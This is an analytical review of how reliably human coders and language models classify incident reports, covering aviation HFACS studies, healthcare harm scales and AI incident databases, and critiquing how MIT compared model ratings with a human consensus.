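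In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, Nikki Olsen returned to the original 19 categories and gave coders findings already extracted from 14 incident reports. Agreement was still low, at 36.1% among four controllers and 34.5% among three human factors specialists. Neither the nanocodes nor the difficulty of finding causes in a narrative can explain this result, and professional expertise in human error did not help. But the coders had taught themselves HFACS from a workbook, and the groups were so small that one unusual coder could change the agreement figure substantially.

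Better design can apparently recover some of the lost agreement. According to the University of New South Wales, recommendations from Olsen's doctoral research improved reliability by more than 20 per cent at every level of a classification system.

### Why Ergai's coders agreed more

Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) got much better results with the same 19 categories in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. They recruited 125 safety professionals at two-day HFACS workshops and asked them to classify 95 causal factors from real accidents. On average, two coders chose the same category for 68.7% of the factors, with a kappa of 0.67, according to the full figures in Ergai's dissertation. When 59 of the coders repeated the task two weeks later, agreement between them was almost the same, with a kappa of 0.66.

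The task was much easier than coding an accident report, because someone had already read the report, decided what the causes were and written each factor as a short statement. In one, the captain of a fishing vessel chose to keep fishing despite forecasts of severe weather, and the word "chose" points towards "decision error".

Ergai had also tested the statements on ten graduate students and rewritten those that were too difficult or confusing. That is good practice when designing a questionnaire, but nobody tests and rewrites incident reports this way.

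The mix of factors probably raised the score too. Ergai used exactly five factors for each category, although real accidents are not spread so evenly. The five categories with the lowest kappas were:

| Category | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Decision error | 0.46 |
| Planned inappropriate operations | 0.49 |
| Inadequate supervision | 0.51 |
| Supervisory violation | 0.53 |
| Skill-based error | 0.56 |

Ergai's review of earlier research found that skill-based errors are the most common unsafe act in most industries, often followed by decision errors. Inadequate supervision is the most common category at its level. People coding an ordinary collection of accidents would therefore use some of the least reliable categories most often, so their overall agreement would probably be lower.

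Even these trained coders disagreed about some statements. One described a construction worker smoking marijuana at work without management's knowledge. Half of the coders called this an exceptional violation, a breach of the rules that management does not tolerate. Another 17% chose "adverse physiological state" and 14% "adverse mental state", apparently because they were thinking of the drug's effects. In another statement, a forklift driver underestimated a container's weight and the forklift tipped over. About 73% blamed the driver's perception and 20% the driver's decision, and Ergai concedes that the statement had too little detail to settle the matter.

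The workshops probably helped as well. HFACS Inc. ran them, and Shappell, one of the taxonomy's creators, advised on the dissertation and co-wrote the paper. Ergai kept the instructors away from the survey, though, so they could not tailor their teaching to it.

Agreement reached in training does not necessarily carry over to real reports. In *An attribute agreement analysis method for HFACS inter-rater reliability assessment*, Cotter and Yesilbas (2018) trained three instructor pilots on the Defense Department's version of HFACS and checked their agreement before letting them code 347 reports of serious Air Force accidents. Agreement between the three was 72% in the last training round, but 53% in a random sample of the accidents they went on to code. Each pilot's repeat ratings in that sample matched the originals 79% to 93% of the time, so each had evidently settled on a different interpretation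 of the codes.

These studies differ in too many ways to show how much each condition matters. But coding AI incidents from news articles is more like the task O'Connor's aviators had than the one Ergai's professionals had, so coders should expect agreement below a kappa of 0.67.

### A taxonomy with a pass mark

Krokos and Baker tested their categories before anyone used them to code an incident. To develop their taxonomy for pilots' reports, later named ACCERS (Aviation Causal Contributors for Event Report Systems), they first had 27 pilots at the airline American Eagle sort causal factors, each named on a card, into groups. Cluster analysis produced nine groups. Three senior pilots reduced these to seven categories and decided which category each factor belonged in.

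More than 100 other pilots then sorted the factors into the seven categories in an online survey. A factor passed if at least 75% of these pilots put it in the same category as the senior pilots had.

| Pilots who agreed with the senior pilots | Factors |
|---|---|
| 75% or more | 22 |
| 51–74% | 34 |
| 50% or less | 35 |

Only 22 of the 91 factors met the 75% standard. Krokos and Baker also accepted the 34 in the middle group, although they expected some to need rewording or moving. One of the 34 was "night visual approaches", which 52% of pilots put under weather and environment, as the senior pilots had, and 28% under human factors. Three senior staff from the airline's safety office resolved the 35 failures by discussion.

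This kind of test takes little effort and needs no incident reports, so the designers of an AI taxonomy could run it before they had any data. But it partly tests vocabulary, because the factors that passed tended to be specific and to have names that resembled their category's name, as "organizational culture" resembles "organizational factors". A pilot can make that match without being able to recognise a poor organisational culture in an incident report.

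Krokos and Baker therefore tried the taxonomy on real reports. In June 2004, six coders from the airline, the Federal Aviation Administration and the pilots' union coded 44 reports. All six gave a primary cause for 36 of them, and on those 36 kappa for the seven categories was 0.44. The team revised the definitions and repeated the trial in August with five coders and 28 new reports. Kappa was 0.42, so the revisions had made no clear difference overall, though the coders found the taxonomy a little easier to use.

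Agreement varied widely between categories. In the first trial, "hardware" had a kappa of 0.78 and "airspace or ATC" (air traffic control) had 0.71, but "human error" had only 0.17 and "human factors" 0.09. For nine of the 44 reports, some coders gave human error as the primary cause and human factors as the secondary one, while most of the others did the reverse. The two groups may well have agreed about what happened. If a tired pilot misreads an instrument, the misreading is a human error and the tiredness is a human factor, and both are part of the same explanation.

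New definitions raised the two kappas only to 0.22 and 0.24. Krokos and Baker recommended removing "human error" from the list of causes and asking in a separate question what had gone wrong. This seems right, and it applies to AI taxonomies too. If "wrong output" and "biased training data" are alternatives in one list, coders will have to choose between a failure and its cause.

They also wanted pilots to classify their own reports, because an analyst who was not on the flight has to guess at missing details. But if only one person codes each report, nobody can measure agreement. A captain and first officer sometimes file separate reports about the same incident, though, and comparing their codes would test how well they agree.

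### Detail and agreement

In every study that measured agreement at two levels of detail, it was lower at the finer level.

| Study | Broader level | Finer level |
|---|---|---|
| Ergai | 84.8% (4 levels) | 68.7% (19 categories) |
| *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, controllers | 64.8% (4 levels) | 36.1% (19 categories) |
| *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, specialists | 56.4% (4 levels) | 34.5% (19 categories) |
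| Krokos and Baker, first trial | 70% (7 categories) | 50% (91 factors) |
| Olsen and Shorrock | 39.9% (categories) | 19.8% (detailed codes) |

These percentages are comparable within a row but not always between rows. Krokos and Baker, for example, counted the share of coders who chose the most popular category, so four of six coders choosing the same one was 67% agreement. Counting the pairs of coders who agreed would give only 40% (6 of 15 pairs) if the other two coders also disagreed with each other.

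Some agreement is inevitably lost as codes become more detailed, because coders who agree on a category can still choose different codes within it. The designer has to decide whether the extra detail is worth the loss. O'Connor thought the Defense Department could cut its 147 codes by at least a third, and warned that even extensive training might not produce acceptable agreement on codes this specific.

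Another option is to record the detailed codes but publish counts only at a level where coders agree. "Overconfidence" and "complacency" both belong to the category "psycho-behavioral factors", so a coder who confuses them doesn't change that category's total. But broad categories don't help when coders confuse one category with another. ACCERS had only seven categories, and its coders still could not reliably separate human error from human factors.

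### The dispute over the 2015 review

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers with data on HFACS's reliability and concluded that most reported acceptable levels. They found higher reliability where coders had more training and where researchers had stayed closer to the original framework.

Burnham (2017), who worked at the Air Force Safety Center but wrote in a personal capacity, accused the review of misrepresenting O'Connor's three studies. The review had listed all three as "reliable" based on their overall scores. O'Connor had attributed those scores to agreement on the many codes that obviously did not apply, and had found agreement on the actual causes unacceptably low.

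Burnham also argued that only six of the 14 papers specifically examined agreement between coders, and that five of those six found it inadequate. Excluding O'Connor's three papers left two negative results and one positive one, which came from a study with just two coders.

Shappell replied that nanocodes "are not HFACS". Organisations write their own to suit their operations, and the review had tried to separate agreement on nanocodes from agreement on HFACS's levels and categories. Shappell also blamed weak results on poor training, small numbers of accidents and the requirement that coders find the causes before classifying them. Analysts normally apply HFACS to causes that someone else has already identified, Shappell said.

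Burnham is right about the overall scores. A taxonomy of causes is meant to identify causes, so high agreement about irrelevant codes cannot make up for low agreement about relevant ones. Shappell's distinction between nanocodes and HFACS is also reasonable, but if it holds, O'Connor's overall scores for nanocodes are not evidence that HFACS is reliable.

O'Connor's 2008 results cannot show whether the aviators agreed on the broader categories. The published figure for each category is an average over its nanocodes, so two aviators who chose different skill-based errors count as disagreeing, even though both thought a skill-based error had occurred. Rescoring the original answers by category would answer this for those two mishaps.

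The other evidence on the original categories is mixed. Olsen's controllers and specialists did badly with them, while Ergai's professionals did fairly well on an easier task. Burnham's count omits Ergai's results, which did not appear in a journal until after the review. HFACS can probably support comparisons of broad categories if well-trained people classify causes that an investigation has already established. There is much less reason to trust counts of individual nanocodes, or counts that untrained coders make from raw narratives.

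Burnham reported that the US Air Force stopped coding less serious ground mishaps (Classes C and D) on 1 October 2015 because DOD-HFACS was unreliable. Shappell thought it "imprudent" to discard the whole framework when the Air Force could have reduced the number of nanocodes. The Air Force avoided collecting misleading counts of detailed causes but also lost the broader counts, which might have been reliable enough to use.

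## Double-coded incident reports in healthcare

Healthcare researchers usually test a taxonomy while using it. Two trained coders independently classify a sample of real incident reports, the team calculates kappa, and one coder then classifies the rest. This design covers a wide range of cases but measures agreement between only two people, who usually belong to the same research team. In the naval aviation experiments, dozens of people classified the same one or two mishaps. Such an experiment shows how much a profession disagrees about a case, but the case may be unusual.

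Williams, Edwards and colleagues (2015), in *Harms from discharge to primary care*, analysed 598 reports about patients leaving hospital in England and Wales. The coders described each incident with up to four codes in chronological order. A second coder independently classified a random 20% of the reports, and kappa was 0.79 for the main incident type, the one closest in time to the patient's outcome. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.78 to 0.81, looks too narrow for a sample of about 120, since the usual approximation gives roughly 0.71 to 0.87.

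Kappas this high are common in healthcare, whereas aviation coders working from raw narratives agreed much less. Better categories may explain some of the difference, but the way these teams work may too.

### The WHO classification

The World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety (ICPS) covers what happened, what contributed to it and how badly it harmed the patient. Many researchers use schemes adapted from it. The version in McMullan, Churruca and colleagues (2024), *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks*, has 14 incident types:

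- clinical process or procedure
- clinical administration
- documentation
- medication and intravenous fluids
- blood products
- nutrition
- oxygen and other gases
- medical devices
- healthcare-associated infection
- behaviour
- falls
- other patient accidents
- buildings and fixtures
- resources and management

Each type has subcategories. Clinical administration, for example, includes handover, admission and discharge.

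Most of these types describe the part of care that went wrong, so a coder can often choose the type from the subject of the report. If a patient slips in the bathroom, the incident is a fall, whatever caused it. Some cases are harder to code. For example, if a nurse forgets to mention a drug at the end of a shift and the patient misses a dose, a coder could choose medication or clinical administration.

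*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* reports the highest kappa, 0.95 for the main incident type. Two researchers classified 20 investigations together, then separately coded the 40 used for the test. Judging by how common each type was in the full set of 300, they would have agreed on about 30% by chance, so a kappa of 0.95 means they disagreed on only one or two of the 40. One of them then coded the other 240 alone.

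Kappa was still high, at 0.82, one level down, where the coders had to separate diagnosis problems from treatment problems, for example. This lower level is more informative because 152 of the 300 investigations had the same main type, "clinical process or procedure".

McMullan and colleagues classified hospital staff's complaints about coworkers whose behaviour had put patients at risk. Two experts in the ICPS coached the coders, who reached a kappa of 0.73 on a 20% sample. The team set aside 160 of the 395 complaints because they had too little detail to classify, and nine more because they didn't describe the risk. The published counts therefore cover only the remaining 226, which were presumably easier to classify.

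Two coders screened 4,112 incident reports from English prisons for *Patient safety in prisons* (McFadzean, Davies and colleagues, 2023). Their agreement (kappa) was 0.89 on whether to exclude a report and 0.82 on the main incident type. The coders could use only what a report explicitly stated, and weekly meetings probably helped them apply that rule the same way.

All these kappas are for one main category per report, which is probably the easiest thing to agree on. Williams's and McFadzean's teams also coded contributory factors but published no kappa for them. The study of investigations didn't either, although its main conclusion depends on those factors. It found that 47% of them concerned the people involved rather than, say, equipment or the organisation, and concluded that investigators still think too simply about causes.

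### The Eindhoven model of root causes

Dutch researchers have tested the coding of causes directly, using the Eindhoven Classification Model. The ICPS draws on this model, according to *Long length of stay at the emergency department*. An analyst writes the event at the top of a diagram and its direct causes underneath, then keeps asking why each cause happened until there is no more objective information. The causes at the bottom of this "causal tree" are the root causes, and the analyst assigns each to one of 20 subcategories.

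| Main category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Technical | External, design, construction, materials |
| Organisational | External, transfer of knowledge, protocols, management priorities, culture |
| Human | External, knowledge-based behaviour, qualifications, coordination, verification, intervention, monitoring, slips, tripping |
| Patient-related | Patient-related factor |
| Other | Unclassifiable |

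"External" means outside the control of the organisation doing the analysis. If a laboratory worker forgets to enter a test result, an emergency department records an external human cause, while the laboratory would have to classify the type of human error. The same mistake can therefore have two correct codes, and adding up different departments' counts would mix them.

Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments*, applied the model to 522 events and found 845 root causes, 46% of them external. A researcher interviewed the staff who had reported the events, so the analysis drew on more than a short narrative.

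The team had already measured reliability on a sample of reports from emergency, surgical and internal medicine departments, scoring agreement on finding causes separately from agreement on classifying them. Kappa was 0.70 for the five main categories and 0.63 for the subcategories. Analysts' descriptions of the root causes averaged 2.0 for agreement on a scale from 0 to 3, but kappa was only 0.45 for the number of root causes in the tree.

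Of the 522 events, 50% had one root cause, 39% had two and nearly all the others had three. If the reliability sample was similar, two analysts would agree on the number of causes by chance about 41% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 corresponds to raw agreement of about 68%. They would then find different numbers of causes in roughly a third of events. This affects cause totals even if every cause is in the right category, because an analyst who keeps asking why for longer will record more causes.

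### Deciding whether anything went wrong

An incident report exists because someone decided the event was worth reporting. Researchers who review ordinary medical records have to make that decision themselves, and they find it difficult.

Gaal, Verstappen and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, reviewed the records of 1,000 Dutch patients. Three reviewers independently read 50 of the records, with these results:

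| Judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether a preventable incident occurred | 0.58 |
| Type of incident | 0.64 |
| Severity of harm | 0.63 |
| First Eindhoven code for the cause | 0.74 |

The reviewers agreed on whether an incident had occurred in 82% to 86% of records, so each pair disagreed on seven to nine of the 50. The other three kappas are very imprecise because a typical sample of 50 would include only about nine patients with an incident, based on 186 of the study's 1,000 patients having one. The figure for causes also covers only the first code, although the 211 incidents had 348 causes.

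A review of prison health records produced a far lower kappa, 0.12, even though the reviewers agreed 92.9% of the time. In McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners looked for avoidable harm in 7,147 records, and two of them independently read at least 10% of the records in each prison. The doctors found harm in only 3.5% of all the records, so when two of them agreed, it was mostly that a record showed no harm.

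The earlier prison study, by the same lead author, had a kappa of 0.82. Its coders classified incidents that prison staff had already reported, whereas the doctors had to find the harm first. Someone also has to decide which events to admit to an AI incident database, and a kappa calculated on the admitted incidents does not measure agreement on that decision.

### Scales for medical harm

Clinicians often disagree about an incident's severity, even though it looks simpler to judge than its cause. NCC MERP, an American council on medication errors, publishes a widely used index based on whether an error reached the patient and how much harm it did. *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* groups the index's nine categories into situations that could cause an error (A), errors without harm (B to D), errors with harm (E to H) and errors that lead to death (I).

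*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) tested the index on 101 users of an American system for reporting medication errors, who each classified 27 scenarios. Some had only the index, while others also had a paper or computer algorithm. Kappa was 0.61, and the algorithms made no difference to agreement. Merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74, so much of the disagreement was between categories that the researchers considered similar.

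The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a Harm Scale for all kinds of patient safety events. Version 1.2 has five levels: no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm and death. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) tested two versions of the scale by sending nine scenarios to hospital managers responsible for quality, risk and safety. With either version, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on a single score in three of the nine scenarios.

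Revising the scale seems to have changed which categories raters confused without reducing their disagreement. Managers using version 1.1 had trouble separating "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm", while those using version 1.2 had trouble separating moderate harm from mild or severe harm. Kappa was 0.51 for the old version and 0.47 for the new one, or 0.58 among more experienced raters.

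Training did not solve the problem either. *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* (Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which nine physicians, nurses and pharmacists each rated the same 400 cases after a standard training session. Kappa was 0.51, assuming that raters would use every level equally often by chance. The raters agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm, and experience did not consistently help.

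Nurses, who often enter the scores in practice, may do worse. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and colleagues found in *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system* that nurses at an American cancer centre scored ten scenarios inconsistently using two versions of the AHRQ scale. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals to classify nine scenarios using categories adapted from the NCC MERP index, and kappa was only 0.21.

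| Scale | Raters | Cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP, nine categories | 101 users of a reporting system | 27 | 0.61 |
| NCC MERP, merged to six | The same 101 users | 27 | 0.74 |
| AHRQ version 1.1 | Hospital managers | 9 | 0.51 |
| AHRQ version 1.2 | Hospital managers | 9 | 0.47 |
| AHRQ Harm Scale | 9 clinicians, after training | 400 | 0.51 |
| Adapted from NCC MERP | 287 nurses | 9 | 0.21 |

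Nearly all the Korean nurses had received patient safety training, but only 63% said it had covered the grades and criteria for reporting. They disagreed especially over how to rate a mislabelled specimen. About 38% called it moderate harm, 23% severe harm and 36% a "sentinel event", the category for an error that may have contributed to a death. Some nurses may have rated what could happen after such a mistake, and others what did happen. CSET's severity scale for AI incidents could cause the same confusion because it rates a narrow escape from death the same as a death.

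These figures probably make the scales look somewhat less reliable than they are, because ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, however far apart the two ratings are. But disagreements between mild and moderate harm still matter if a hospital investigates only incidents rated moderate or worse.

Using several raters helps. Anatchkova and colleagues estimated that the average of three people's ratings would have a reliability of 0.85. This coefficient is not a kappa. It measures how well the ratings separate more serious cases from less serious ones, and it rises with the number of raters because one person's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has:

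reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, 0.85 for three raters implies about 0.65 for one. Walsh, Harik and colleagues found pharmacists slightly more consistent than physicians or nurses, so two pharmacists could replace three physicians and still reach 0.83. For a different scale, which measures the potential harm of medication errors, *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates* cites a recommendation of at least four experienced judges. An AI incident database that can't pay three people to rate every incident could still pay them to rate those that might involve death or serious injury.

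### Agreement beyond the research team

A Finnish study shows how much a high kappa can depend on who does the coding. Hospital staff voluntarily report incidents in a system called HaiPro, and someone in their own unit, usually a nurse, classifies them. *Inter-rater reliability of medication error classification* (Holmström, Järvinen and colleagues, 2018) examined whether these classifications from 36 healthcare organisations could be pooled.

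Two researchers classified 96 medication errors from a random sample of 288, using the same form as the hospitals. One of them then classified the rest of the sample, and the team compared this researcher's answers with the hospitals' original ones.

| What the coders recorded | Kappa between researchers | Kappa between researcher and hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss or actual error | 0.81 | 0.83 |
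| Type of error | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Whether the error harmed the patient | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Severity of the outcome for the patient | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Whether contributing factors were known | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Whether the management of the error was known | 0.83 | 0.14 |

Holmström and colleagues considered a kappa of at least 0.41 acceptable. Agreement between the researchers reached that level on 40 of 41 variables, but agreement between the researcher and the hospitals reached it on only 11 of 42, all of which concerned the type of error or whether it was a near miss. The hospitals' data on harm and causes were therefore unfit to pool. If the team had followed the usual design and published only the agreement between researchers, the scheme would have looked reliable on almost every variable.

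The researchers started with advantages, having studied medication errors for years and clarified the instructions beforehand. When some kappas were low, they revised the instructions again and each reviewed their own classifications. The paper does not make clear whether the published kappas were calculated before or after this revision.

Some of the researchers' high kappas are also less impressive than they look. "Organisation and leadership" has a kappa of 0.79 as a contributing factor, but the researcher who classified all 288 errors didn't attribute any of them to it. Two coders cannot get a high kappa on a yes-or-no category that one of them never uses, so the score probably reflects agreement about which reports mentioned any contributing factors at all.

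The hospitals were not necessarily wrong when they disagreed with the researchers. The researchers found more contributing factors in the same narratives, perhaps because they understood better how organisations contribute to errors. But a ward nurse may know things about an incident that nobody wrote down. Holmström and colleagues recommend that future studies use trained classifiers who know the units, since researchers may be too "academic" about everyday practice.

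Even among people doing the same job, the choice of coders can change the result. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether each of 319 cases was an adverse event or was due to the patient's underlying disease. All 30 agreed that seven cases were not adverse events, but they never all agreed that a case was one. A majority found an adverse event in 111 cases, while one reviewer found them in only 22. A study with two coders uses just one of the 435 possible pairs in a group of 30, and then relies on one member of that pair to code most of the data.

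Discussion between two coders corrects only the cases they both coded. For *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a nurse independently reviewed 35 medical records, about 1% of the total. Kappa was 0.59 before discussion, which raised agreement from 85.7% to 100%. If disputable judgements occurred at a similar rate in the other 99% of records, hundreds of those judgements were never discussed.

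Developers who code reports with their own taxonomy also have the advantage of knowing what they meant by each category, even where the definition is unclear. Williams and colleagues developed their own codes over several months from the kinds of incident they found in the reports. This is a good way to make categories fit the data, but the team's kappa of 0.79 does not show that people outside the team could use them equally well. Beaubien and Baker had a similar objection to the early HFACS trials run by its founders.

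Researchers can reply that a detailed research taxonomy is meant for trained teams, not untrained nurses. If one small team classifies every report, its members need to agree with one another but not with the whole profession. On this view, joint practice and weekly meetings are part of the method, so it makes sense to include them when testing the taxonomy.

This is a good reply when the same team does all the coding and compares only its own counts. Even then, a test at the start of a project cannot detect a coder whose interpretation changes later, or a new member who learns the rules differently. The three pilots who coded Air Force accidents, for example, agreed less once their training was over. Coders should therefore keep double-coding a random sample throughout the project. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error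 (SESAME)*, ask researchers to describe how they checked the quality of their reviewers' work, which would help readers judge whether double-coding continued.

The reply does not work when different teams' counts are combined, or when someone else adopts the taxonomy. HaiPro's intended users were the hospital classifiers, whose answers did not match. For an AI taxonomy that several organisations plan to share, a better test would be to train two teams separately, give them the same written codebook and compare how they classify the same reports. Any rule that one team had settled in meetings but that was missing from the codebook would show up as disagreement.

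## Agreement on AI incident reports, by people and by language models

Few researchers have measured whether coders agree about AI incidents, and most of their tests are small. Many of the tests involve a language model, because reading every report by hand takes too long. Agreement between people matters even when only a model will do the coding, because researchers judge the model against people's labels.

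### Two experts and ten incidents

The AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify AIID reports, had been running for over a year when MIT published a pilot study of its reliability in June 2026. Until then, the main evidence of its reliability came from spot-checks. Based on these, Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few. Mylius, who built the tool, does not say how many incidents the spot-checks covered or whether the human saw the tool's rating first.

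For the pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on 10 incidents. They followed the same instructions as the model and were told to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere. MIT chose one incident from each of its seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers classified each incident in five ways:

- the severity of each of 10 types of harm
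- the risk level under the EU AI Act (minimal, limited, high or unacceptable)
- the cause, using MIT's three labels for entity, intent and timing
- one of seven risk domains
- one of 24 subdomains

Weighted kappa was 0.56 for the EU risk level but 0.31 for severity. Most of the medical harm scales had unweighted kappas of about 0.5 or 0.6, and unweighted kappas are usually lower than weighted ones. MIT's experts therefore seem to have agreed less than hospital managers did, though this was only one pair of people.

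The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, but they come from just 10 incidents, so misreading one report could affect several ratings. Many of the ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale, because most incidents cause only a few types of harm. The Uber crash, for example, killed someone but did no significant environmental damage.

The scale has since grown to 13 types of harm in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, including psychological harm, "epistemic harm" and child sexual exploitation and abuse, which were not in the pilot. Psychological and epistemic harm will probably be harder to rate than injuries or financial losses. In the earlier spot-checks, Mylius found that the tool and the human differed more often on qualitative categories than on quantitative ones.

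### Higher scores from easier tests

The developers of a taxonomy for AI security incidents agreed more closely with one another. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) describe how two of them coded 16 incidents and then changed several questions and explanations. Three of them used the revised version to code five incidents. The overlap between their labels, measured with the Jaccard index, averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.78.

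These coders had helped to design the taxonomy, so they should have known what its categories meant. They still disagreed about how to classify harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an attack could work against other AI systems, and there is no standard way to test this yet.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) divides the failures of AI systems into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operational. An engineer at Meta classified 20 incidents using only their descriptions and the class definitions, without examples or any discussion of Bajaj's labels. The paper reports that the engineer and Bajaj chose the same class for all 20 incidents (kappa = 1.00), when chance would have given 21% agreement.

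The second coder was not on the research team and had to rely on the written definitions, which strengthens the test. But 20 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%. The test also covered only five of the six classes. For the sixth, operational failures, Bajaj had no real examples, only composites based on anonymised company cases.

The descriptions probably made the task easier as well. They came from Bajaj's own dataset, and at least one of them stated the cause, which news articles often don't do. The engineer thought that an error by a Waymo car could be either model drift or an evaluation failure, but both coders chose evaluation because the stated cause was a gap in testing.

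Bajaj discloses that the engineer also specialises in evaluating language models and wrote a paper on AI failures that Bajaj cites, so the two may share assumptions that other coders would not. For instance, invented legal citations could count as model drift because of how they arise, or as a compliance failure because of their legal consequences. Both coders classified them by their consequences, but another expert could reasonably have classified them by how they arise.

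Bajaj also wrote a keyword program to classify the incidents, and its classes matched Bajaj's own for 49 of the 50 incidents in the full dataset. Bajaj developed the keywords using those incidents, so the result shows little about how the program would do on new ones. Bajaj acknowledges this and describes the result as a check of consistency.

### CSET's two annotators

A much larger test may be possible with existing public data. According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators work independently on each incident classified under the second edition of CSET's taxonomy. Others then review their work, and a random selection gets a further quality check before publication. The database has separate records for each annotator.

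The database's description of the procedure includes no agreement figures for these records, and it is unclear whether anyone has published any. For most fields, calculating them would only require matching the records by incident number and counting how often both annotators, one or neither gave each answer.

The results would be especially useful because CSET breaks its judgement of harm into steps. Annotators answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether an AI system was involved, whether its behaviour can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome, and whether someone identifiable was harmed. They then use these answers to assess the level of harm. If they disagreed about the level, their earlier answers could show where the disagreement began. Researchers could also use the results to test Hoffmann and Frase's expectation that annotators agree more easily about tangible harm than about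 intangible harm.

Agreement probably varies with how much the annotators are allowed to infer. They can record discrimination only if there is clear evidence of it. But when they list the data that went into an AI system, they can include a type of data that the report does not mention if it probably contributed to the harm. Two careful people are more likely to disagree about the data than about discrimination.

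Anyone doing this analysis should first check whether the public records contain the annotators' original answers. If the annotators changed their answers during review, the records would overstate how well they agreed on their own.

### "Known" and "potential" causes

Annotators using Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) can mark a label as "known" if they are nearly certain it applies, or "potential" if their confidence is only above average. They also link each label to a passage in the reports and explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, Pittaras and McGregor found an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident but only 1.2 goals, so most of the labels concern what outsiders find hardest to establish.

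*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that uncertainty about matters such as cause and severity is unavoidable. GMF's distinction between known and potential causes is a sensible way to handle incomplete reports. A cautious analyst can count only the known causes, while someone looking for new failure modes can include the potential ones.

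Pittaras and McGregor give no agreement figures, so readers can't tell whether two annotators would mean the same thing by "potential". One test would be whether annotators agree more often on known labels than on potential ones. Another would be to check how many of the potential causes were right once an investigation has established what happened.

GMF's procedure makes independent coding difficult. Annotators consult the labels on similar past incidents, so an early mistake about one translation system could spread to the next. They can also create new labels, so two people may give the same cause different names. Pittaras and McGregor planned to show new annotators the labels that others had chosen. This might improve the final labels, but it would make agreement between annotators meaningless as a test.

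They also interpret disagreement as a sign that the incident is opaque, which is sometimes true, but the category could equally be at fault. If annotators disagree about most of the labels for one incident, the reports are probably unclear. If they disagree about one label across many incidents, its definition probably needs work.

### Eight models and a consensus

After classifying the 10 incidents separately, MIT's two reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus label for each rating. MIT compared eight language models' ratings with this consensus, and used the agreement between the two reviewers as the baseline a model should reach. Four of the models were from Anthropic (Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), one from OpenAI (GPT 5.2) and one from Moonshot AI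 (Kimi K2.5).

| Classification | Models' results with the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Harm severity | Several beat the human baseline, led by Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 |
| EU risk level | Four of the eight scored below zero |
| Cause | All eight comfortably beat the baseline |
| Domain | Most were close to the baseline, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above it |
| Subdomain | Those that fell short did so by about one incident |

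Four models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) had a negative weighted kappa for EU risk level, meaning their ratings were further from the consensus than chance would predict. MIT thinks the models had trouble telling the definitions of the levels apart. The Act's levels depend largely on what a system is for, not on how much harm it did. When reading a report about a death, it is easy to miss that the chatbot implicated in it may still be "limited risk".

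MIT then had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their EU ratings, especially where the ratings differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. MIT tested each clarification separately and all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications. MIT concluded that language models classify with "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" and are a viable way to expand the tracker.

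### Why matching the human baseline proves little

MIT tested the revised prompt on the same 10 incidents it had used to write the prompt, so the prompt has not had a fair test. Opus 4.6 had reviewed the ratings that differed from the consensus and suggested clarifications to correct them. Some of these may help with any incident, but others may only fix mistakes on these 10.

Choosing the best of several prompts also favours lucky ones. A prompt that leads a model to the right level for 60% of all incidents has a 17% chance of getting at least eight of 10 right. If six such prompts had independent results, the best of them would do that well about two times in three. Revising a prompt is normal practice. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), for example, used a model to identify the work tasks involved in incidents, and its prompt also needed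 changes after agreement on a sample of 100 fell short of the target. But the final version needs testing on incidents that were not used to revise it.

A more basic problem is that MIT compared the models with the consensus, but compared the humans with each other. Suppose each reviewer is right about 80% of incidents, they seldom make the same mistake, and their discussions always lead to the right answer. They would agree with each other about 64% of the time, but each would match the consensus 80% of the time. A model that matched the consensus 70% of the time would beat the 64% human baseline, even though it was less accurate than either reviewer.

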